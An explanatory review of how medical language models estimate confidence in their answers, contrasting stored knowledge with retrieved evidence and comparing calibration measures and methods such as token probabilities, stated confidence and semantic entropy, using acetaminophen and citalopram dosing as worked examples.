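# Uncertainty in the medical knowledge stored in language models, and how to combine it with retrieved evidence

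## Stored knowledge, retrieved evidence and what calibration means

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict which words come next. In training, it learns a good deal of medicine, including drug doses, symptoms, side effects and treatment guidelines. It can answer a medical question from this stored knowledge alone, or software can first add documents, database entries or test results to the question. Both the stored knowledge and the documents are sometimes wrong. Research on uncertainty in medical language models therefore aims to estimate how reliable the stored knowledge is on a given question and how much weight it should keep when outside evidence is added.

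Many people already act on such answers. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, surveyed 3,488 US adults in June 2026 for the Pew Research Center. They found that 34% use chatbots for at least one health reason; 25% use them to find out what is causing symptoms and 22% to learn about treatments. Of these users, 47% rate the information extremely or very helpful and another 48% somewhat helpful. (Helpful is not the same as correct. Someone who can't check a dose may well find a wrong one just as helpful.)

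Suppose someone asks a language model how much Extra Strength Tylenol an adult can take in a day, and the model answers 4,000 mg from memory. The active ingredient is acetaminophen, also called paracetamol. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tells consumers in *Don’t Overuse Acetaminophen* that 4,000 mg is the adult daily maximum across all the medicines a person is taking. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, relied on the same figure in *Can I Take Another Dose?* (Kousar, Han and colleagues, 2026), which tested eight models on 230 questions about nonprescription painkillers.

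Now suppose the software fetches the product's label and the model answers again. The label allows two 500 mg caplets every six hours and at most six caplets, or 3,000 mg, in 24 hours. The lower figure applies to this product, and Kousar and colleagues graded their questions that way. But the 4,000 mg answer was correct for a broader question, and much of the apparent conflict between memory and documents arises because one answers a broader question than the other.

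Here the retrieved page was right, but a retrieved page can also be out of date. In August 2011 the FDA told doctors in a *Drug Safety Communication* (2011) to stop prescribing the antidepressant citalopram above 40 mg a day. A study of 119 people had shown that the drug alters the heart's electrical activity more as the dose rises, and the earlier label had allowed 60 mg for certain patients. A model that learned mostly from older text could still answer 60 mg, and this page would correct it. But the page now carries a notice that it is out of date. It rules out citalopram for patients with congenital long QT syndrome, an inherited heart-rhythm disorder. In a later *Drug Safety Communication* (2012), the FDA softened that to "not recommended" because some of those patients have no good alternative. A system that retrieved the 2011 page would get the right maximum dose but outdated advice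 on who may take the drug.

For each medical question, we must decide how much to trust the model's stored knowledge before retrieving any evidence, and how much a particular retrieved page should change the answer.

### Memory, retrieval and tools

A model's parametric knowledge is what it can answer using only its trained weights. The weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts, and a large model has billions of them. No single weight holds the dose limit for Tylenol, so nobody can look it up, check its date or correct it as they could in a database. The weights also don't reflect label changes made after training stops.

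Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, named the standard test of this knowledge "closed-book question answering", after the kind of exam. They took T5, a Google model that had learned by filling gaps in web text, and trained it further to answer general-knowledge questions with no document supplied. Bigger models stored more, and on one set of quiz questions the score rose from 23.8% for a model with 220 million parameters to 42.3% for one with 11 billion. Roberts and colleagues also pointed out that the training objective doesn't guarantee that a model will learn any particular fact, and that their model produced realistic-looking answers when it was unsure. Current models score far higher, but their training still doesn't guarantee that they will learn a particular fact.

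*Fact or Guesswork?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is the medical counterpart. It took single facts from the Unified Medical Language System, a large database of medical terms and the relations between them, and turned each into a statement for the model to judge true or false. This tests recall without the chains of reasoning that exam questions require. Three in four statements were false, so always answering "false" would have scored 75%. OpenAI's models of 2023 and 2024 averaged 83%, only eight points above that baseline, and 69% on the true statements alone. Meta's Llama 3 models averaged 68% overall, below the baseline.

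Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) fetches documents at the moment of the question and places them in the model's input. The name comes from Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. Their system had two parts. A retriever searched 21 million short passages of Wikipedia and returned the five or ten that best matched the question; a generator then wrote the answer from the question and the passages together. One of their two versions computes the probability of an answer *y* to a question *x* as

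$$p(y \mid x) \approx \sum_{z} p_\eta(z \mid x) \prod_{i} p_\theta(y_i \mid x, z, y_{1:i-1})$$

where *z* runs over the retrieved passages. The factor $p_\eta(z \mid x)$ is the retriever's weight for a passage. The factor $p_\theta$ is the generator's probability for the next piece of the answer, given the question, the passage and the answer so far. Parametric knowledge enters through θ, the generator's weights.

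In words, the generator works out an answer from each passage, and the system averages these answers, giving more weight to passages that match the question better. No term in the formula accounts for whether a passage is accurate or current, so for a question about citalopram, an old label gets about as much weight as the new one. Most current systems use a simpler method, which *A Systematic Study of Retrieval Pipeline Design for Retrieval-Augmented Medical Question Answering* (2026) describes as retrieving documents from an external collection and giving them to the model as context.

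A model given retrieved documents can still answer from memory. On one standard test, Lewis and colleagues found that their system correctly answered 11.8% of the questions for which no retrieved passage contained the answer. *When Retrieval Doesn't Help* (2026), a study of biomedical question answering, lists as a limitation that a model may answer correctly from parametric knowledge without using the documents. A correct answer under RAG is therefore weak evidence that the model used the documents. The usual remedy is to ask every question twice, with and without retrieval. *When Cases Get Rare* (2026), a benchmark of clinical questions that guidelines don't cover, does this by comparing answers from memory with answers given alongside retrieved case reports.

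A model can also fail to apply facts that are in its input. When Kousar and colleagues gave their eight models a sheet of the relevant dosing rules, accuracy rose for every one. GPT-5.6-terra, an OpenAI model from 2026, improved from 54.8% to 67.0% but still got a third of the questions wrong.

A tool is any outside program that a model can call, such as a search engine, a dose calculator or a drug-interaction checker. A model usually receives documents whether or not it asked for them, but an agent, a system built around tools, has to decide whether to call a tool. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how systems use uncertainty, describes this as a choice between relying on parametric knowledge, calling a tool and asking a person. Most of the methods it reviews address whether to call a tool, but few address how to handle errors in the result.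 In the Tylenol case, most would help the model decide whether to fetch the label, but few would help it if the label was the wrong one.

### Confidence, and three things it is not

A model's confidence in an answer is a number meant to be the probability that the answer is correct. If a model answers "4,000 mg" with confidence 0.9, then nine in ten similar answers given with that confidence should be correct.

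Such a number could come from the probabilities a model computes as it writes. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. This probability is the factor $p_\theta$ in the formula above. After the initial training on text, developers train the model further on example answers and on scores for its own answers to make it behave as an assistant. This post-training raises the probability of answers that people or automatic graders preferred, so answers with a token probability of 0.9 may not be right 90% of the time.

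The other obvious way to measure a model's confidence is to ask the model to state it. Kousar and colleagues used both methods. They had all eight models state a confidence from 1 to 10, and for the five models whose internals they could access, they also read the probability of the chosen answer letter (A for yes, B for no, C for not enough information). They used letters because a model can split its probability among different wordings of the same answer, such as "4,000 mg", "4 g" and "eight caplets", which are different sets of tokens.

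An answer is right or wrong regardless of the confidence a model reports with it. Kousar and colleagues give two responses from GPT-4o-mini as an example. The model correctly answered no when a person asked about taking 1,500 mg of paracetamol at once, and it reported a confidence of 9 out of 10. It wrongly answered yes, with the same confidence, when a person asked about taking 2,000 mg at once, twice a day. It had compared the total with the 4,000 mg daily limit and missed the 1,000 mg limit for a single dose.

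A model's fluency is separate from its accuracy. It can recommend 3,000 mg or 4,000 mg in equally polished prose, because training on text teaches fluency best. In *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025) use "hallucination" to mean output that is plausible but false or made up. They argue that it does more damage in medicine than in most fields, partly because patients often lack the background to notice it.

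Confidence in a claim also differs from the strength of the clinical evidence behind it. A model might be right to assign a probability of 0.99 to the statement that a guideline recommends a treatment, even if the recommendation rests on one small trial. *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (Tayebi Arasteh, 2026) treats evidence strength as a graded property separate from truth, because even well-supported claims are sometimes overturned.

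### Uncertainty in the model and uncertainty in the question

A confidence of 0.6 can come from two quite different situations, and they call for different remedies.

Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge. For example, the maximum dose of citalopram for a healthy 40-year-old is settled at 40 mg. If a model splits its probability between 40 and 60 mg because its training text contained both the old and new labels, the uncertainty is entirely epistemic, and giving the model the current label would remove it.

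Aleatoric uncertainty lies in the question or the case. The FDA's maximum for citalopram is 40 mg for most adults but 20 mg for patients over 60. If someone asks for the maximum and doesn't give an age, a model that had memorised every label perfectly still couldn't give one correct number. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Ambiguity*, define aleatoric uncertainty as the entropy of the distribution of correct answers given the question:

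$$U_{\text{aleatoric}}(x) = H\big(p(y \mid x)\big) = -\sum_{y} p(y \mid x)\,\log_2 p(y \mid x)$$

Entropy measures how widely probability is spread. Suppose a quarter of the people who send this question are over 60. Ignoring the other reasons for a lower dose, the correct answer is 40 mg with probability 0.75 and 20 mg with probability 0.25, so the entropy is about 0.81 bits. If the person adds "I'm 45", the entropy drops to zero.

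Aleatoric uncertainty is irreducible only as long as the question stays the same, though textbooks tend to call it simply irreducible, as do Liu and colleagues. Their own system reduces it by checking whether a question is ambiguous and, if so, asking the user to clarify before it answers. In practice, aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty differ in where the missing information can be found. For example, a drug's label can supply missing facts about the drug but not the patient's age.

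Confusing the two does harm, which Kousar and colleagues happened to measure. Of their 230 questions, 42 lacked a decisive detail, such as the time of the last dose, so the right response was that there was not enough information. Giving the models a sheet of dosing rules raised overall accuracy for all eight, but six then recognised fewer of the incomplete questions. GPT-5.4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model of 2026, recognised 69.0% of them without the sheet and 33.3% with it. The sheet supplied knowledge about the drugs but not the missing patient details, and the models too often answered as though it had supplied both.

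### Measuring whether confidence can be trusted

A confidence score can have good calibration, good discrimination, or both. Calibration is how closely confidence matches the share of answers that are correct at that confidence. Discrimination is how well confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones. Three measures cover most of the literature. Below, a model gives *N* answers; answer *i* has confidence $p_i$, and $y_i$ is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't.

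Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the answers into *M* bins by confidence, compares average confidence with accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{k=1}^{M} \frac{|B_k|}{N}\,\Big|\,\text{acc}(B_k) - \text{conf}(B_k)\,\Big|$$

Here $B_k$ is the set of answers in bin *k*, acc is the share of them that are correct, and conf is their mean confidence. The best score is zero. The choice of bins is a convention. Kousar and colleagues used ten, while Li and colleagues used twenty and plotted accuracy against confidence for each bin without reducing the plot to one number. Such a plot, called a calibration curve, also shows the direction of the error. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence.

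The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared distance between each confidence and what happened:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower is again better. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, ignores the size of the numbers and looks only at their order. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting half:

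$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{N_1 N_0}\sum_{i:\,y_i=1}\;\sum_{j:\,y_j=0}\Big(\mathbf{1}[p_i > p_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathbf{1}[p_i = p_j]\Big)$$

$N_1$ and $N_0$ are the numbers of correct and incorrect answers, and **1**[·] equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. A score of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

Suppose a model answers ten dose questions, each with confidence 0.9, and gets seven right. All ten fall in one bin, so the ECE is 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2. Each correct answer adds 0.1² = 0.01 to the Brier sum and each wrong one adds 0.9² = 0.81, so the Brier score is (7 × 0.01 + 3 × 0.81) / 10 = 0.25. All 21 pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer are ties, so the AUROC is 0.5.

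If the answers stay the same but every confidence is lowered to 0.7, the ECE becomes 0, which is perfect, and the Brier score improves to (7 × 0.09 + 3 × 0.49) / 10 = 0.21. The AUROC is still 0.5, because the seven right answers and the three wrong ones all have the same confidence. Assigning 0.9 to the right answers and 0.6 to the wrong ones instead gives a perfect AUROC of 1 but an ECE of 0.25.

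| Confidence on ten answers, seven of them correct | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 on every answer | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.7 on every answer | 0 | 0.21 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 on the correct answers, 0.6 on the wrong ones | 0.25 | 0.115 | 1.0 |

The last row has the worst calibration error of the three but is by far the most useful for catching mistakes. A rule that fetches the label whenever confidence is below 0.75 would fetch it for all three wrong answers and none of the correct ones. When every answer has a confidence of 0.7, any threshold fetches the label either always (as 0.75 does) or never.

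The Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination. For answers that share one confidence *p* and have accuracy *a*, it equals (*p* − *a*)² + *a*(1 − *a*). The first term is the squared calibration gap, which is 0.04 in the first row of the table and zero in the second. The second term, 0.21, comes from mixing right and wrong answers at the same confidence, and only better discrimination can reduce it.

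(Ten answers are also far too few for a real verdict. A model whose 0.9 meant exactly 0.9 would still get seven or fewer right out of ten about 7% of the time, so a calibration error computed from thinly filled bins is partly noise.)

Deciding when to look something up, or when to pass a case to a doctor, mostly requires discrimination. Weighing a remembered dose against a drug label also requires calibration, because Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability on new evidence, uses the starting probability without correcting it.

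The measures can improve together. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) describes models trained to store very few facts and rely on the text they are given. On questions with a supporting text, these models had an ECE of 0.091, against 0.128 for ordinary models, a Brier score of 0.187 against 0.214, and an AUROC of 0.781 against 0.742. But Zhang and colleagues cite work on models that attempt the same problem several times, in which the confidence methods with the best overall calibration were often poor at telling correct attempts from incorrect ones.

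On the painkiller questions, stated confidence was poorly calibrated and separated right answers from wrong ones poorly. GPT-5.6-terra, which Kousar and colleagues ran with step-by-step reasoning turned off, averaged 0.921 confidence when it was right and 0.864 when it was wrong, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.346. GPT-5.4-mini had the lowest ECE of the eight models, at 0.234, and averaged 0.872 confidence when right and 0.779 when wrong. Token probabilities were no better in the five open models, with ECEs from 0.331 to 0.450.

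GPT-5.6-terra's confidence averaged about 0.89 and its accuracy was about 0.55. That gap accounts for practically all of its ECE, so its confidence was too high nearly everywhere. Subtracting about 0.35 from each confidence score would bring the average level with accuracy, but it would not change the ranking of the answers, and wrong doses would still score almost as high as right ones.

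## Estimating confidence from a model's answers

The painkiller study measured confidence by the number a model stated and by the probability of its answer letter, and neither worked well. Two other common methods are to show the model its own answer and ask whether it is true, and to ask the same question many times and count how often the answers agree. All four use only the model's output, while the probes in the next section read its internal activations. The four methods differ in how much computation and what access to the model they need. *Just how sure are you?* (2026), a paper on questions about medical images, notes that methods based on agreement need several runs of the model for every question.

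Suppose a model wrongly gives 60 mg as the maximum daily dose of citalopram, as the old label did for some patients. This answer should get a low confidence score, but whether it does depends on how the model produced it.

### The probability of the answer's tokens

The model computes its token probabilities anyway, so reading them takes no extra computation, but some companies don't release them. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2025) had to exclude Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini models from its main tests in 2024 for this reason.

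The researchers gave nine other models 2,522 questions from the US medical licensing exam. Each model picked an answer letter and stated its confidence from 0 to 100, and the researchers also recorded the probability the model assigned to that letter. In every model, the letter's probability separated right answers from wrong ones much better than the stated confidence did. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, the most accurate of the nine at 89%, the AUROC was 0.87 for the letter's probability and 0.70 for the stated confidence. The corresponding figures were 0.84 and 0.58 for Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, and 0.71 and 0.51 for Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model whose stated confidence was barely above the 0.5 expected from chance.

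The probabilities are good enough to use as a filter. With the best threshold for Llama 3.1 70B, 96% of the answers above it were correct, compared with 59% of those below it. Bentegeac and colleagues chose each threshold on the same questions they scored, so a hospital should expect somewhat worse results. The threshold was 99% for Llama and rounded to 100% for GPT-4o. The probabilities cluster so close to 100% that the filter relies on small differences between them, and a probability of 97% does not mean the answer has a 97% chance of being right.

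Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, found the same crowding on science and mathematics questions across most families of models trained to follow instructions. Many of the models put nearly all their probability on one letter, whether or not it was correct. This result is mostly compatible with the exam study, because they judged the scores by calibration, which crowding ruins, while the exam study used the AUROC, which depends only on the order of the scores.

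When a model reasons in writing before it answers, the reasoning has usually named the answer by the time the model writes its letter. The letter's probability therefore largely measures whether the letter follows from the reasoning. In Müller and colleagues' tests, OpenAI's gpt-oss models and Mistral's Magistral settled on one option early, and its probability rose toward 1. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 considered several options in their reasoning, and their probabilities stayed spread out.

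Longer answers are harder to score because the software has to combine the probabilities of many tokens into one number. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (Ren, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) shows how averaging them can go wrong. A model incorrectly diagnosed "anticholinergic toxicity", a kind of drug poisoning. It gave the first of the name's five tokens, "Ant", a low probability. The other four were easy to predict once "Ant" was in place, and their high probabilities raised the average to 0.754.

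For example, if the first token of a diagnosis has a probability of 0.10 and the other four have 0.98 each, the average is 0.80, but the product, which is the probability of the whole name, is 0.09. Multiplying is less misleading here, but it gives any long answer a lower score and splits the probability of one diagnosis among all the ways of wording it.

Perplexity is a common compromise. It is the inverse of the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so predictable text has low perplexity whatever its length, but it still favors familiar answers. *Conditional Perplexity Scoring for Large Language Model−Generated Differential Diagnoses in Case Reports* used a separate model to score lists of candidate diagnoses for 392 published cases. The correct diagnosis had lower perplexity than the average wrong one in about 88% to 91% of the lists, but lower perplexity than every wrong one in only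 about a quarter.

A token probability is the model's estimate of how likely a token is to come next. If the model's training text mentioned the 60 mg limit far more often than the 40 mg one, it may give "60" the higher probability.

### Asking whether the answer is true

The P(True) method gives the model the question and its own answer, then asks whether the answer is true or false. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) defines the score as the probability of the token "True". This requires one more short run and, again, access to token probabilities. Without that access, one can ask repeatedly and count how often the model replies "True", which is the formula Ren and colleagues give.

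Having a model check its own answer might catch errors such as confusing a single dose with a daily total, because checking an answer is a different task from producing one. It also avoids the problem of wording, since the model rates the claim and the software reads only one token. But the same weights write and check the answer, so a model that learned the old citalopram label will probably write 60 mg and then confirm it.

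Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, tested a strong version of P(True). They showed the model a few worked examples and several of its own alternative answers before asking whether its answer was true. Over 30 combinations of models and question sets, including a life sciences set, P(True) had an average AUROC of 0.698. Semantic entropy, a sampling method described below, averaged 0.790. The models were open models from 2023, and P(True) seemed to improve with model size, so the result may understate how well it works with current models.

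There is little medical evidence. Ren and colleagues tested P(True) on Llama 3.1 in a task that required naming a diagnosis. They revealed each case in six steps, from 1% to 100% of the patient's information, and checked whether confidence rose with accuracy. For P(True), the correlation was between 0.23 and 0.59 on the three sets of cases, and with only six points, none of these correlations was statistically significant. The correlation was much higher when the model stated its confidence directly, at 0.87 to 0.97.

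### Asking for a percentage

Anyone using a chatbot can ask it for a numerical confidence estimate, either along with its answer or in a second prompt that contains the question and the answer. Both methods use only a few extra tokens and require no special access to the model.

A model generates its confidence score the way it generates other text, by writing the figure that tends to follow a similar answer, and that figure is nearly always high. In the licensing-exam study, every model typically gave scores of 90 or more, in multiples of five. *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs* reports the same pattern on a ten-point scale. Grok rated its confidence 10 on 69% of its answers, and GPT-4o mini rated its confidence 9 on 84%. The strongest correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.124.

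Stated confidence is no more reliable with real patients. *Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage* tested a model's predictions of a dangerous loss of blood flow that can follow bleeding around the brain. The model's stated confidence averaged about 74 when it was right and 73 when it was wrong. About a quarter of its high-confidence predictions were incorrect.

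A model's stated confidence also changes without good reason. Ren and colleagues added one or two turns to consultations from one of their sets, repeating in different words what the patient had already said. The patient's condition hadn't changed, so the confidence should have stayed the same. Across the versions of a single case, stated confidence varied by about 48% of its mean, compared with 15% for an average of token probabilities.

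By contrast, *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* (Boie, Reis and colleagues, 2026) reports fairly good calibration in newer models. The study asked six models 100 questions from each of 20 specialties in MedMCQA, a large set of medical exam questions, and used a second prompt to ask how confident they were in each answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.060, GPT-5 had 0.063 and GPT-4o had 0.127. Gemini 2.5 ranked second in accuracy but fifth in calibration, with an ECE of 0.094.

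The problem probably hasn't gone away. In *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases*, Han, Shin and colleagues (2026) tested three of the same models on 94 multiple-choice cases with ultrasound and other images. These cases were much harder, and the calibration error rose as accuracy fell.

| Model | Accuracy, exam questions | ECE, exam questions | Accuracy, ultrasound cases | ECE, ultrasound cases |
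|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 | 67.0% | 0.176 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 | 48.9% | 0.340 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 | 43.6% | 0.468 |

The two studies used different prompts and settings, and estimates from 94 cases have wide margins of error. Still, the simplest explanation is that a model looks well calibrated when it usually gives a confidence of about 90% and gets about 90% of the questions right. A program that printed 90 after every answer would also have looked well calibrated on the exam questions, and Boie and colleagues don't report an AUROC, which could distinguish a model from such a program. The painkiller results fit this explanation, since GPT-5.6-terra, which is newer than any model in the table, was badly calibrated on questions it often got wrong.

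Calibration also varies between specialties. In Boie and colleagues' results, the average ECE was 0.041 for questions about skin, where accuracy was highest, and 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, where accuracy was lowest. So a hospital can't assume that a calibration figure from one department applies to another, let alone that a figure from exam questions applies to patients.

Calibration aside, there are signs that stated confidence has begun to help distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. On the ultrasound cases, the confidence stated with the first answer had an AUROC of 0.719 for GPT-5, 0.706 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and only 0.532 for Gemini 3 Pro, the most accurate model in that study.

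### Asking many times

The last method uses the randomness in how a model picks its tokens. If the software asks the same question ten times, a model that has learned the answer firmly should give it every time, while a model that is guessing should give several different answers. The simplest confidence score is the share of answers that match the most common one.

With free text, the software first has to recognise different wordings of the same answer. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, proposed grouping the samples by meaning before measuring their spread, and named the result semantic entropy. Farquhar and colleagues developed it into a procedure for catching false answers:

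1. Ask the question several times (they used ten) with some randomness.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each one implies the other. A second language model, or a smaller model built for the purpose, makes this judgement.
3. Give each group *c* a probability *p(c)*, either from the token probabilities of its answers or, more simply, from its share of the samples.
4. Compute the entropy over the groups:

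$$H = -\sum_{c} p(c)\,\ln p(c)$$

Suppose that ten answers to the citalopram question fall into three groups. Seven mean 40 mg, two mean 60 mg and one means 20 mg. Then

$$H = -(0.7\ln 0.7 + 0.2\ln 0.2 + 0.1\ln 0.1) \approx 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80 \text{ nats}$$

Entropy calculated with the natural logarithm is measured in nats, and 0.80 nats equal 1.16 bits. If all ten answers had meant 40 mg, the entropy would be zero. Without the grouping, ten different wordings would give an entropy of ln 10, or 2.30 nats, even if they all meant 40 mg.

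The version that counts samples needs only the model's text, so it works on closed models. Han and colleagues found that about ten samples were enough to stabilise the scores, but ten runs can take a lot of time and tokens with reasoning models. On an ultrasound case, GPT-5 took 71 seconds and about 6,300 tokens for a single answer. Ten answers took an average of about 16 minutes of processing, inflated by a few stalled calls, and 64,000 tokens. Running the ten in parallel would save time but not money.

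Entropy isn't a probability, so it has to be converted into a confidence score, and the choice of score affects calibration. In the citalopram example, the share of the most common answer is 0.70. Han and colleagues also used a score that divides the entropy by its largest possible value and subtracts the result from one. With five answer options, the same ten samples would score 0.50. Both scores tend to rank questions in much the same order, so their AUROCs are close, but for GPT-5 the ECE was 0.206 with the share of the most common answer and 0.140 with the entropy score.

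Agreement measures how stable an answer is. Farquhar and colleagues built their method to detect errors they call confabulations, which are wrong and arbitrary. In their medical example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes gave the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes G12D. Resampling exposes this kind of error because the answers vary.

Entropy across samples can't expose an error that the model makes every time. If a model learned only the old citalopram label, all ten samples will give 60 mg and the entropy will be zero, which indicates the highest confidence even though the dose is wrong. Farquhar and colleagues say their method doesn't help with consistent errors learned from training data. Ren and colleagues describe the same problem in diagnosis. When a patient reports little more than a fever, flu, a cold and pneumonia are all possible,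 but the model has seen so much about flu that it answers flu nearly every time. Something similar seems to have happened with Gemini 3 Pro on the ultrasound cases. Its answers, including the wrong ones, tended to repeat from run to run, and a majority vote over 20 samples didn't raise its accuracy.

High entropy can also be a false alarm. In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, a model answered a question about a launch date with "1998" in one sample and "1 October 1998" in others. The grouping step treated these as different meanings and flagged the answer as unreliable. Questions with several right answers cause the same problem, since a model that names a different real side effect of citalopram each time will look as if it were guessing. High entropy also doesn't distinguish epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty, and the worked example may well mix the two.

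Testoni and Calixto (2025) ran the widest medical test of this method in *Mind the Gap*. They had ten open models write full answers to 1,810 questions from eleven specialties, then mapped the answers to the multiple-choice options. Semantic entropy from ten samples was the best method overall. Scores from the token probabilities of the long answers did poorly on both calibration and discrimination. An earlier study they cite, which tested older models, also found that agreement between answers worked best.

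How well the method worked depended on the model, but it could work well even for a weak model, if the model's answers varied more on the questions it got wrong. In a run with more randomness than the main one, the AUROC of semantic entropy ranged from 0.665 for Mistral 7B to 0.898 for a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest model, answered only 42% of the questions correctly, but its AUROC was 0.868, slightly above that of Llama 3.3 70B, which answered 77% correctly.

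It depended on the subject as well. A biomedical model, OpenBioLLM 70B, was the most accurate on questions about procedures and operations, and on those same questions it had the worst calibration and discrimination. For OpenAI's GPT-4.1, the AUROC ran from 0.95 in clinical psychology to 0.50 in speech-language pathology. (Testoni and Calixto also report excellent calibration for GPT-4.1, but some of these figures can't be right. In speech-language pathology it answered 31% of the questions correctly, and the average of ECE and Brier score that they give, 0.016, is possible only if the scores separate right from wrong almost perfectly. An AUROC of 0.50 means they didn't separate them at all.)

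The same samples can also produce a short list of answers instead of a score. Conformal prediction lists every option that appears in a large enough share of the samples. The required share is set using calibration questions, whose answers are known, so that the list contains the correct answer, say, 90% of the time. Testoni and Calixto drew 20 samples per question. DeepSeek-R1's lists contained the correct answer 93.8% of the time and averaged 1.18 options. Llama 3.1 70B's lists contained it only 85.5% of the time, so for that model the 90% rate set on the calibration questions did not hold on the test questions.

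Running a model ten times per question may be impractical for some clinics, so Testoni and Calixto tested a method that needs only one run, for models that show their reasoning. They counted the tokens, questions and uses of "Wait" in the reasoning, then fitted a simple regression to these counts using answers already marked right or wrong. This performed nearly as well as semantic entropy. However, they tried it on only two models, and on the less common specialties it helped one much more than the other. It also couldn't be used on the GPT models in their study, which didn't show their reasoning.

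Another option is to combine agreement with stated confidence. Han and colleagues multiplied the share of samples that gave each answer by the average confidence stated with that answer. If 12 of 20 samples choose option A with an average confidence of 80%, option A scores 0.6 × 80 = 48. The table gives the AUROC of three scores on the ultrasound cases.

| Model | Confidence stated with the first answer | Share of the most common answer | Share × stated confidence |
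|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.532 | 0.790 | 0.826 |
| GPT-5 | 0.719 | 0.740 | 0.767 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.706 | 0.668 | 0.676 |
| GPT-4o | 0.597 | 0.577 | 0.629 |

The combined score did best for three of the four models, though with 94 cases most of the differences within a row are well inside the margin of error. Han and colleagues also devised the score after the fact, on the same cases. It had the lowest calibration error for GPT-5, at 0.098, partly because multiplying two numbers below one gives a smaller number, which helps when a model is overconfident. On easy questions, the same multiplication could make the score too low.

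### Checking a diagnosis against the findings

The methods so far score the answer and assume the question is complete, but a patient's first message rarely is. Ren and colleagues describe someone who reports stomach pain, nausea and a slight fever. Appendicitis fits, but so do several other conditions, and a model could name appendicitis in every sample without having enough information to distinguish it from the others.

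Their own method, MedConf, is meant to measure what is missing. The model first proposes a diagnosis. The software then retrieves 15 passages about that disease from medical papers, textbooks and Wikipedia, and the model turns them into a list of expected symptoms, each with a level of importance. Using what the patient said, the model marks each symptom as supported, missing or contradicted, then writes a score from 0 to 100 based on all the marks. In the appendicitis example, the fever is marked as supported, but other decisive signs are missing and the score is 30.

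Ren and colleagues compared MedConf with 27 other methods on 583 cases from three datasets, using Llama 3.1 and GPT-4.1. MedConf's AUROC was between 0.672 and 0.796, which was 0.02 to 0.11 higher than that of the best other method they list. It was also the most stable of the four methods they tried when they repeated a patient's statements in other words. In simulated consultations, the software kept asking questions until confidence passed a threshold. With MedConf, it reached a correct diagnosis 36% of the time after about 18 turns. With the model's plain stated confidence, it was also correct 36% of the time but took 25 turns. The average of token probabilities was high from the start, so with that measure the software stopped after five turns and was correct 24% of the time.

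These results call for some caution because MedConf's AUROC for Llama 3.1 on one set of cases is 0.722 in the main comparison but 0.772 in a later test of its components, in what looks like the same setting. The components clearly matter, since the AUROC fell to 0.639 without the levels of importance and to 0.657 without the symptom list, both below the 0.670 from simply asking for a percentage. MedConf's last step also still relies on the model stating a number, though with better information.

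MedConf measures how closely a patient resembles the textbook description of the proposed disease. It should therefore give a low score to a correct diagnosis in an unusual patient, and a high score to a wrong diagnosis that shares most of its symptoms with the right one. It doesn't apply to questions with no symptoms to check, such as the one about the citalopram dose.

### Which method ranks best, and when

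When a model answers a multiple-choice question directly and releases its token probabilities, the probability of the answer letter is a confidence estimate that is hard to improve on without more computation. It isn't known whether sampling ten answers would do better, because Bentegeac and colleagues didn't sample repeatedly and Testoni and Calixto didn't test single letters. The two studies reached opposite conclusions about token probabilities mostly because Bentegeac and colleagues used the probability of a single token that gave the whole answer, while Testoni and Calixto averaged over long answers in which most tokens had no bearing on the decision.

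When a model writes a full answer to a complete question, agreement between sampled answers is the best-supported measure of confidence. The evidence comes from Testoni and Calixto in medicine, and from Müller and colleagues, who compared four methods on 685,000 answers to science and mathematics questions and found that only agreement was well calibrated.

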